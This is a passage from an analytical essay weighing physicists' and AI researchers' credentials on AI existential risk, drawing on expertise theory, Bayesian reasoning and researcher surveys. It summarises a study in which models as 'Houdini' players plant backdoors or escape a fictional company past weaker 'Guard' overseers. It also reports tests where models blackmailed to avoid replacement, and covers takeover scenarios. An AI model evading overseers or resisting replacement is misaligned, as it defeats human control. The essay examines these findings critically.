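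The next paper, *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), has even less to do with AI risk. It presents a program for symbolic regression, which means finding the formula that fits a table of numbers. Kepler did this by hand when he found, after four years and about 40 failed attempts, that Mars moves in an ellipse. The program looks for simplifications that a physicist would look for. Given data on gravity with nine variables, it used the units of measurement to reduce them to six. It then used a neural network to find that some variables mattered only through the difference between them, and that the formula split into two factors, which it solved separately. The program recovered all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software recovered 71.

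The equations and the program had a respectable reception in a fairly small field. Other researchers adopted the equations as part of SRBench, the field's standard test, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), although critics objected that the sampled data did not look like real physics. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) ranked the program among the five best at recovering the exact formula, but other methods predicted more accurately when the true formula was unknown.

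### Maps, curves and guards

Tegmark's work came closer to the dispute in October 2023. LeCun had said in April that language models had a very superficial understanding of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models made by LeCun's employer, Meta. They fed in the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activity inside the network, and fitted a probe, a simple formula that converts this activity into latitude and longitude. When tested on places not used to fit it, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in location. A similar probe explained about 84% of the variation in when historical figures had died. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had the "basic ingredients of a world model".

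They also recognized that a probe could score well even if the model represented only which country each place was in, because the probe itself could learn where the countries were. So they trained probes with an entire country left out. The errors more than doubled but stayed well below those expected by chance, which they called weak evidence that the model itself represented where the places were.

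In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Barenholtz pressed the same worry much harder. He replaced the language model with lists of numbers that record which words often appear near one another, and used the same kind of probe. These lists explained 50–59% of the variation in location and 42–57% of the variation in year of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Barenholtz did not test every finding in the original paper, including the individual neurons that respond to place and time, but his comparison makes the map look much less impressive. For judging Tegmark's credentials, it matters more that Tegmark produced evidence on a question that divided LeCun and Hinton, and that he and Gurnee released their data, which allowed a critic to rerun the analysis.

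In April 2024, Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Tegmark, proposed a new design for neural networks in *KAN*. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a signal by a number, and each neuron then applies a fixed curve to the total. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own curve, which training adjusts. The researchers reported that small KANs could match larger ordinary networks on small scientific problems, and that the curves made KANs easier for people to interpret.

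Other researchers responded quickly. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) cites versions for images, graphs and optical hardware, as well as sceptical assessments. One sceptical test, Yu, Yu and Wang's *KAN or MLP* (2024), appeared within three months. It gave both designs the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation, and found that the new one did better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks were generally better with pictures, sound and text, and when given the same kind of adjustable curve, they matched or beat the new design on formulas too. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) found the new design the safer default on a physics problem, though its lead nearly vanished against a well-tuned ordinary network. The new design seems to be a useful tool for scientists that has not replaced the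 networks in leading AI systems.

The last paper addresses control directly. One plan for controlling superintelligence is to have a trusted AI supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would work. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini". The group rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind expects to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first supervisor and the final system, the chain of supervision succeeded this often:

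| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among the other players and eliminate them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that playing at escape is very different from a real escape. In the wargame, a third language model determined what happened and introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of the games.

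Oversight failed about 90% of the time in two of the games, which is similar to the 90% probability of an existential threat that Tegmark quoted the same year. If his number came from the games, they support much less than he claimed, because they test one plan at one gap in ability, and a real company could use other safeguards or decline to build the stronger system.

### What this record qualifies him to judge

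In May 2014 Tegmark had done none of this work, so the credential objection was accurate. He did not yet have what sociologists call contributory expertise in machine learning, which is the ability to do a field's work rather than only discuss it well. That had changed by November 2018, when Brooks told his Oxford audience about a physics professor at MIT who had never given a talk on AI there. Brooks may have been right about the talks, but Tegmark had published a paper on deep learning from MIT two years earlier. By 2025 he had two papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, as the reference lists of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and the study of hardware show.

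Tegmark isn't the first author of any of the five papers, so an outsider can't tell how much of the detailed work was his. The same is true of most senior professors, including those in AI. The papers give him a reasonable claim to be heard on how networks store information and how to test a scheme for supervising them. They don't show that he can predict when superintelligence will arrive, and working on them didn't give him the experience of training a leading model, which Coxon had at 27.

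Tegmark reached his conclusion about AI before he had any expertise in machine learning, so the expertise can't have led him to it. Bengio and Hinton changed their minds after they had the expertise, which makes their change better evidence. Tegmark's later work could have shown him that he was wrong, and he still thinks he was right, but by then he was president of an institute that campaigns on the danger. His experiments, which other people can repeat, therefore deserve more weight than the fact that he kept his opinion after doing them.

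### A physics prize for neural networks

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics made the two groups even harder to separate. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared it for "discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", in the words of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024).

Hopfield's network, from 1982, stores pictures and can restore a damaged one. It borrows its mathematics from magnetic materials, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet pointing one way or the other. Each pixel i has a value sᵢ of +1 or −1, each pair of pixels has a connection of strength wᵢⱼ, and the whole network has an energy

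E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs. If two pixels match in the stored pictures, training makes their connection positive, so that the energy is lower when they match. Given a damaged picture, the network goes through the pixels and changes any whose change would lower the energy, until it settles on the most similar stored picture. Hinton used this network as the basis for the Boltzmann machine, which uses statistical physics to learn the typical features of its examples and can produce new ones.

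Some people doubted that the work honoured by the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was physics. Durrani (2024) defended the award in the *Physics World* article *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*. He called Hopfield "a fully fledged condensed-matter physicist" and Hinton a computer scientist, and argued that physics had "paved the way" for AI. A member of the prize committee similarly told reporters that the two men's work rested on "physical understanding", according to ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics*. They have a good case for Hopfield's network, but it gives no extra authority to a cosmologist, who could spend a whole career without using the physics of magnetic materials.

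The prize also means that a warning about AI from a Nobel laureate in physics may come from an AI researcher, so the title alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Hinton became a physics laureate, but his entire case rests on his experience with neural networks. On the day of the award he said he was worried about "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control", according to Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*.

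Hopfield is the best example of someone in both groups. He signed the pause letter in 2023 as the "inventor of associative neural networks". On 8 October 2024, he joined a press conference at Princeton by video from England, according to Princeton University's *Princeton's John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024). CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024) reports that he called recent advances in AI "very unnerving" and warned of a possible catastrophe if people did not keep the technology in check.

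His reason, reported in Geo News' *Nobel laureate who helped create AI 'worried'*, was that "as a physicist" he was unnerved by something he did not understand well enough to know its limits. He wanted researchers to treat understanding as an essential need of the field. He might have meant the kind of understanding they have of his own network, which can be proved to settle eventually because every change lowers its energy. Researchers have no proof nearly as useful about what a large language model will do next.

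Hopfield gave no date or probability, and his authority is also limited, since he was 91 and his prizewinning invention was more than 40 years old. But he was reporting that people don't know how these systems work, which doesn't require special knowledge of the latest model, and engineers at the companies that build them would mostly agree. Ignorance of a system's limits is a good reason to study it and be careful with it, but it doesn't show that the system will do harm.

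### Physicists who run AI companies

Some physicists who warn about AI also build it. Dario Amodei earned his doctorate in physics at Princeton, where he studied networks of nerve cells. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic with him, was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. In 2020 he led research with OpenAI which found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow.

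Physicists often look for curves of this kind. In 2016 Ng had said that nobody could predict the next breakthrough, but this curve gave companies reason to expect better models without one, provided they spent more money. It predicted only average error, not which new abilities would appear or whether they would be dangerous. Still, Kaplan, who came from physics, helped with the question of timing by measuring language models.

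Amodei's and Kaplan's physics degrees do not give them the experience that critics demanded in 2015, or remove the commercial interests that critics complained about in 2026.

### Physicists against the deadline

Other physicists have argued against the more alarming forecasts. Sixteen days after Coxon's resignation, Edwar Davila Montenegro, who describes himself as a physicist and materials researcher, objected to how people were repeating Coxon's warning that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) feared that people would keep the date but drop the "could". He saw no defensible basis for telling the public that extinction within four years was established science.

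He argued that such a forecast needs a separate argument for each step. Companies would have to develop dangerous abilities by the date and use them, and the AI would then have to defeat every safeguard and kill everyone. Rising scores on a programming test don't show that all these steps would happen. Multiplying a guessed probability for each step can also mislead, because the uncertainties may be connected. For instance, if safeguards fail at one company, they may be more likely to fail at the next.

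He was equally careful about experiments. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies, and some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The testers had deliberately left the models few harmless options, so the result showed a possible mechanism but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. By the time he wrote, OpenAI's agents had hacked a real company, so serious misbehaviour was no longer confined to simulations, though a single incident doesn't show how often it happens either.

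Davila Montenegro thought that credible ways for AI to do severe harm could justify precautions before anyone had a precise probability. He objected to false precision, but thought declaring AI harmless would be just as careless. Physicists who warn about AI are sometimes falsely precise too, and Tegmark's 90% is an obvious example.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, went further in November. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) accepted that a machine could outthink the best human at nearly everything, the claim Hawking and Tegmark had worked hardest to establish. He complained that writers on extinction spend tens of thousands of words on how such a machine might acquire bad goals but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it would kill everyone. His main example was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity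 in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

Kaveh thought that such scenarios treat the world as a chessboard, where the cleverer player always finds a way to win. In the real world, building a civilisation of machines requires moving an enormous amount of material around the globe, and people might notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. This is more of a physicist's argument than much of the earlier debate was, and it is a good reason to doubt a date as close as 2030.

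Slow logistics are a weaker reason to doubt that extinction could ever happen, because they would only delay an AI that could wait. A weapon that spreads by itself, such as an engineered virus, would also need far less transport, though somebody would still have to make and release it. Davila Montenegro also stressed that AI depends on chips, electricity and cooling, but he drew a more cautious conclusion. He pointed out that an AI could do harm with existing infrastructure, and that better software can do more with the same machines.

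### What the label predicts

Physicists in this dispute usually accept that a machine could in principle outthink people. Even Kaveh says he always assumed it. The label "physicist" is therefore a fair guide to how someone will answer Brooks's doubt about whether a brain is a kind of computer. Davila Montenegro and Kaveh also paid attention to energy and materials, which computer scientists may be quicker to take for granted, but two essays are too few to show a general pattern.

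On the other points, a physics background is almost no guide to what someone thinks. Wilczek expected machines to take decades or centuries to overtake people, while Amodei runs a company that is trying to build such machines soon. Philip Ball, who argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, has a doctorate in physics himself. All of these people either chose to speak or were picked by a journalist, so their statements can't show which view is more common among physicists.

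"AI researcher" is a loose label too. It covers Brooks, who built robots, and Coxon, who trained language models, and neither man's work would have prepared him to do the other's. A listener learns more from what a speaker has worked on, and when. Tegmark changed fields completely between the 2014 newspaper article and the Munk debate, while Hawking never changed fields.

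## What expertise a judgment about AI risk needs

Tegmark has run experiments on neural networks, and Coxon has trained language models. That experience helps them judge only the parts of AI risk that depend on how neural networks behave, and much of the risk depends on other things.

### Five claims and the people who know about them

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument about superintelligence step by step. (Uuk works for FLI.) Slightly rearranged, the argument's five claims are that very capable AI is possible, people will build it within a certain time, it will pursue aims its makers did not intend, people will fail to correct it, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

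The table gives a rough rating of how much a specialist's ordinary work helps in judging each claim. A safety researcher studies how AI systems go wrong and how to make them do what people intend.

| Claim | Physicist | ML researcher | Safety researcher | Security specialist | Social scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI is possible | Much | Much | Some | Little | Little |
| It arrives within a given time | Little | Some | Some | Little | Some |
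| It pursues unintended aims | Little | Some | Much | Little | Little |
| People fail to correct it | Little | Some | Much | Much | Much |
| The result is catastrophic | Some | Little | Some | Some | Some |

Physicists do best on possibility, but their argument for it takes no advanced physics, and LeCun accepts the conclusion too.

On timing, an ML researcher knows what current methods do badly, and an economist may know how long companies can keep spending on them, but neither can predict when someone will have a new idea. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how far to trust LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, concludes that the subject has no real experts, at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do. Like nearly everyone else, the three men had failed to foresee AI's recent acceleration, and they knew less about the newest models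 than the people building them.

The claim about aims is partly philosophical. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found he could not eat. Anyone can learn from the story that a request may leave out something important. But it takes experiments to find out whether training gives a language model aims that nobody wanted, and safety researchers run them. An ML researcher who works on image recognition understands training but may never have looked for such aims.

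Judging whether people could correct an AI requires knowledge of computer security and institutions. An AI that its makers want to switch off is in some ways like an intruder who already has a password, and security specialists know how intruders stay in a network after being noticed. People who study organisations are better placed to judge whether a company would switch off a product that earns it billions.

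Knowing how a neural network learns doesn't help someone estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill or whether the survivors would recover. Physicists can say something about energy and materials, as Kaveh did, but epidemiologists and historians probably have more useful knowledge. The expertise needed also depends on which catastrophes count as existential. Swoboda and colleagues count only extinction, but if a permanent worldwide tyranny also counts, political scientists become more relevant.

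The claim about unintended aims isn't needed when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who easily repurposed a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A chemist could judge how many of these anyone could make, but neither Hawking nor LeCun was trained to do that.

### Trespassing

No profession in the table does well on every claim. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

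Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts who judge questions in another field without its evidence, its skills or both. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions.

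Hawking went beyond his expertise less than his critics suggested. He said in 2014 that AI "could" end the human race, and in 2016 that nobody knew whether it would turn out well or badly. But he was confident that a full AI would redesign itself faster and faster. That is a claim about software, and he had neither the evidence nor the skills to support it.

According to Ballantyne, trespassers can respond well by becoming less confident or by acquiring the expertise they lack. The philosopher Al Mele took the second, harder option. When neuroscientists said they had shown free will to be an illusion, he learned enough neuroscience to assess the claim. Tegmark did something similar by publishing research in machine learning. But he has no comparable record in computer security or the study of institutions, and his estimate of a 90% probability of an existential threat depends on both.

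LeCun already had the expertise in AI that Tegmark had to acquire. But "zero concerns" about extinction is a confident answer to the whole question, including the parts about institutions and weapons, so LeCun is also making judgments outside his field. Critics who object to physicists' credentials overlook this because they treat AI risk as a question within AI.

Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing useful to contribute, which is Ballantyne's own reason for ignoring astrologers. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this excuse convinces only people who already think the field is worthless. LeCun comes close to using it when he says that people in AI safety have an agenda. Another excuse is that the trespasser's own field has settled the matter. Physics may come close to settling whether thinking machines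 are possible, but it doesn't settle any later step in the argument.

The remaining excuse, which Ballantyne expects to be among the most common, is that the trespasser's skills carry over. Skills sometimes do. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But skills often fail to transfer to less similar tasks, or people apply them where they don't belong. When researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three quarters gave a number, even though the question didn't include the information needed to answer it.

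Expertise can partly transfer to a new field. Historians who did not specialise in America interpreted documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high school students did, though not as well as specialists in American history. A physicist who moves into machine learning may be in a similar position, since both fields use statistics and look for simple laws in messy data. Physicists' habit of fitting curves was useful when Kaplan measured how language models improve with size. Ballantyne advises asking for a track record in the new field, as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to play some.

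*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who strays outside their field still trespasses even if they say they are no longer speaking as an expert. That rule seems too strict for an interview, but Wilczek's admission that he might seem an odd choice to discuss the future of mind didn't make his forecast any better.

*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne doesn't properly answer who decides which group owns a piece of intellectual territory, and that he neglects the good that trespassers do. Research on the extinction of the dinosaurs supports the second objection. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and two nuclear chemists proposed that an asteroid had caused it, which most specialists now accept. Because the team included a geologist, the example also supports Ballantyne's own suggestion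 that trespassers should work with colleagues from the other field who can check their answers. Tegmark wrote his 2014 article with Russell, so he had such a colleague for machine learning from the start.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

Requiring everyone who judges a field to have worked in it would be too strict. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who introduced the idea of contributory expertise, distinguish it from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without doing its work. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a person can gain interactional expertise by talking with practitioners for long enough, and can then make technical judgments as good as theirs. Grant reviewers and managers of large scientific projects depend on this ability.

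Collins acquired this expertise among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the planned machine would work. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise almost to the required level, and that the 4-kilometre version would gain the rest of its sensitivity from its length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the large detector would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it could introduce noise, though he thought this would be a routine engineering problem.

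After nearly ten years with gravitational-wave physicists, Collins answered non-mathematical test questions so well that judges took him for one of them. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't.

If they are right, it is false that people who don't do the work cannot judge where it is leading, which is premise 2 of the credential objection. But that doesn't make Hawking a credible judge, because although he could repeat Omohundro's argument accurately, there is no sign that he could have questioned an ML researcher about training a network as Collins questioned Barish. Tegmark probably had interactional expertise in machine learning before he had contributory expertise, since he had spent years organising meetings with its leading researchers. LeCun has contributory expertise in machine learning, but it is less clear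 whether he has it in AI safety. He has proposed a design for safe AI but hasn't built it, and he sometimes answers a cruder argument than the one safety researchers make.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, rejected the idea that being a scientist gives someone authority over science in general. They wrote that outside their own specialism, scientists have nothing special to offer to technical decisions and should count as ordinary citizens. On this view, Hawking's Cambridge professorship in physics gave him no more authority on neural networks than any other citizen. But Collins and Evans also count people with long experience and no formal qualifications as experts, which would support a self-taught safety researcher's claim to expertise.

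They found that the scientists closest to a dispute are usually the slowest to become certain. Outsiders hear a simplified account that leaves out the doubts. A physicist who learns about AI from summaries should therefore be suspicious of feeling surer than the people who train it. LeCun fits the pattern less well, because he is very sure of himself and works at the centre of machine learning, though he is further from research on how people might lose control of it.

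### Are AI developers the wrong experts?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, applied the credential objection to the people who raised it. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he called most AI researchers the "wrong experts". He argued that knowing how to develop AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits.

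The comparison works for the claims about aims and correction, but not for timing, since knowing about cement helps in estimating when a building will be finished. It is also limited because experts on emergency exits have learned from many fires, while safety researchers have never seen a superintelligence and have learned from experiments and incidents such as the July hack.

Yampolskiy wanted listeners to discount commentators without formal training in the subject, as they would ignore a lawyer's opinion on cancer. His examples included psychologists and web developers, but he meant the rule for both sides of the debate, so it would also exclude Hawking. He thought AI developers had an obvious conflict of interest too, because their careers and stock options depended on nobody slowing the work down. Discounting both groups leaves safety researchers, including Yampolskiy himself.

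Agreement among AI safety researchers is open to the same doubt as agreement among Anthropic's staff, because many of them were presumably worried about AI before they entered the field. Yampolskiy defines AI risk sceptics partly as people who doubt the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", and a sceptic could fairly reply that a community formed around a worry was bound to agree about it. Oncologists also choose their field because they think cancer is serious, but people outside oncology can see that the patients are ill.

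Some sceptics also suspect that safety researchers warn about AI for the money. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptics' arguments, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that if safety turned out to be easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs, humanity would be better off than if nobody had considered the problem. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that researchers would quickly notice if their jobs became unnecessary.

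A reasonable compromise is to trust safety researchers most on what they have measured. When Engels, Tegmark and their colleagues report how often one model fooled another in a game, other researchers can repeat the games. A safety researcher's overall estimate of the probability of human extinction is harder to check, so the way people enter the field matters much more when judging it.

### Goldman's advice to the novice

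A listener who can't follow any of these specialists must still decide how much to believe them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

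Alvin Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense knows many true answers to a field's main questions and has the skill to answer new ones. Nobody can yet show that they are this kind of expert on AI risk. An expert in the weak sense knows the existing evidence and arguments thoroughly, even if their conclusion is wrong. The physicist Max Tegmark has a good claim to be an expert in the weak sense, because he has been discussing superintelligence since 2014.

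A novice can sometimes check an argument directly. If it depends on technical claims they cannot assess, they can still watch how the experts argue. An expert who answers every objection, while the opponent leaves several unanswered, probably knows more. Asked why a machine would want to survive, Hawking repeated Omohundro's argument. LeCun's remarks about testosterone and orangutans did not rebut that argument, so a novice could fairly mark him down on this point. Tegmark also deserves a lower mark, for assuming "by definition" that AI would become better than people at everything. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth delivery, because a speaker can practise it.

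The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about AI risk, so agreement among experts is little help in deciding whom to believe. Credentials are also of limited help. According to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, they show that established experts consider someone competent in their field's methods and basic facts. LeCun's Turing Award is evidence of competence in deep learning, and Hawking's professorship was evidence of competence in physics, but there is no credential for forecasting human extinction.

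Hawking's interests give the least reason to doubt his judgment, since he had nothing to sell, although he advised FLI. Tegmark runs FLI, and LeCun runs an AI company. Goldman shows how much interests can matter by citing a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He adds that a whole field may share a bias, for example towards overstating its results to attract money, which outsiders will find hard to detect.

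Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Very few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions are repeatedly right must know something. Predictions of human extinction can't be tested this way, so a novice has to judge people by their predictions about nearer events, such as what language models would learn to do. Hawking made hardly any predictions of this kind that anyone could check.

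### What a warning is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Goldman used it to show how much one opinion should add to another. The following example uses invented numbers, and its result depends on them.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. The odds are then 1 to 19. When someone gives a warning, the listener multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is

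(chance of this warning if the danger is real) ÷ (chance of this warning if it is not).

Suppose the danger has a 5% probability of being real, or odds of 1 to 19, and a specialist would warn 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The specialist's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Someone with no relevant expertise is less able to tell the difference, and might warn 25% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. That person's warning is only 1.25 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the probability to about 6%.

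| What the listener hears | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 3 | 13.6% |
| One non-specialist | 1.25 | 6.2% |
| Ten independent non-specialists | 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3 | 32.9% |
| Ten non-specialists repeating one source | 1.25 | 6.2% |

So ten famous people with no expertise in AI could together count for more than one specialist, but only if they reached their opinions separately. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru and Y a follower, the ratio for both together is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

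(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if it is false).

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so this second ratio is 1 and Y adds no evidence. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds none if that rate doesn't depend on whether the guru is right.

Gates, Hawking and Musk were not Tegmark's followers in this sense, but if his initiative prompted all three, as *Scientific American* reported, their warnings were not independent. Goldman allows some extra weight to a person who agrees after hearing another's reasons and looking for flaws in them. If the first of ten warnings has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and each of the others has a ratio of only 1.05, the probability rises to about 9%. That is probably a better estimate for the famous people who voiced worry in 2015 than either 6%, which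 counts only the first warning, or 33%, which treats all ten as independent.

A motive to warn makes specialists' warnings weaker evidence. Suppose that half of all specialists would warn whether or not the danger was real, because warnings bring in donations or make their product sound powerful, while the other half behave as before. Specialists then warn 80% of the time if the danger is real and 60% if it is not. The ratio of these rates is 1.33, down from 3, so a warning raises the listener's probability to less than 7% instead of 14%. This can happen without anyone lying, since the motive may affect what specialists sincerely believe.

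The same calculation works for people who chose their field because they were worried. If 95% of safety researchers would warn about a real danger and 90% about an imaginary one, one more warning should barely change a listener's probability. But if one of them says that AI is safe, the ratio is 5 ÷ 10, because 5% would say so if the danger were real and 10% if it were imaginary. The listener's probability should then fall by about half, to 2.6%.

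Pressure to keep quiet, by contrast, weakens the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. If it silences half of the specialists who would otherwise warn, they speak up 30% of the time when the danger is real and 10% when it is not, so the ratio for a warning is still 3. The ratio for no warning rises from 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5, to 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.8. Listeners should therefore be less comforted by calm AI researchers if those researchers could lose investors or a job by speaking up.

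Nobody has measured these ratios for Hawking, Tegmark or LeCun. The calculation also treats the warning as a single claim, though a speaker may be a specialist on only part of it. LeCun's ratio may be high for claims about how language models learn but close to 1 for claims about whether governments would shut them down in time.

### When the author should not matter

In the Bayesian example, the listener knows that somebody gave a warning but not why. Once the listener knows the reasons and can check them, the speaker's identity should matter much less. For example, a listener already persuaded by Omohundro's argument should not raise their estimate again each time another physicist repeats it.

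Ordinary people can check an argument when it starts from facts they can confirm and proceeds by steps they can follow. Researchers can check each other's work when they publish what is needed to repeat it, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with their data on Llama-2. A speaker's credibility matters much more when people report what only they have seen. Readers had only Coxon's word that executives were more frightened in private until Hubinger and Amodei supported parts of his account. Credibility also matters when a step requires technical judgment, such as whether training can give a machine reliably good values.

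Philosophers disagree about what listeners who have formed their own opinion should do with an authority's. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes two positions. One is that the opinion of someone reliably better informed should replace the listener's own reasons, because mixing the two would make the listener wrong more often. The other is that it should be added to those reasons. Replacement makes sense for a patient with a good doctor. For AI risk, it would require an authority with a proven record on the whole question. Nobody has such a record, so adding the authority's opinion to one's own reasons is safer.

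Physicists can also make it easier to judge their arguments separately from their credentials. Ballantyne notes that experts can avoid trespassing on another field by making conditional claims, which say what follows if that field's findings are true. A cosmologist could say that if ML researchers can build a machine that outthinks people, and safety researchers cannot control its aims, humanity may lose a very long future. The cosmologist would be responsible only for the size of that future and for the reasoning, and listeners could ask the other specialists about the rest.

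But even a careful listener can miss a gap in an argument. Barish's argument about the detector seemed complete, and Collins expected readers who followed every step to find it decisive. Its weak point was a difference between the prototype and the full machine that Barish had not mentioned. Collins knew to ask about it only because he had spent years listening to physicists. An argument about AI may have a similar gap, so even when every step looks right, it is worth finding out whether people who know the subject have examined it.

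## What surveys and past predictions show about specialists

Scott Alexander's list of ten researchers could not show how common their views were. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics, asked Fellows of AAAI, the AI researchers' association, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied, or 41% of those he asked, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

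Etzioni wrote that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the results as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell noted that 75% of the Fellows expected superintelligence eventually, and argued that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore climate change.

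They preferred a survey by Nick Bostrom, who had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers what consequences human-level AI would have, as well as when it would arrive. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This survey is much closer to the question, but a result can be bad on balance without being an existential catastrophe, so the 15% overstates how much existential risk these researchers saw.

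Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an unnamed Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and wrote that "time will tell". He did not explain how a question about dates could show what people thought about danger. The ten years have passed and nobody has built superintelligence, so the Fellows were right about the only part of the survey that anyone can check. Russell and Bostrom were also right about that, since neither had said superintelligence was close.

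### Three surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run a longer series of surveys. She surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and 738 responded in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares those results with a similar survey from 2016.

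| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the researchers had published | Two conferences | Two conferences | Five conferences and a journal |
| Response rate | Somewhat above 15% | About 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the question about timing | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
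| Share who wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

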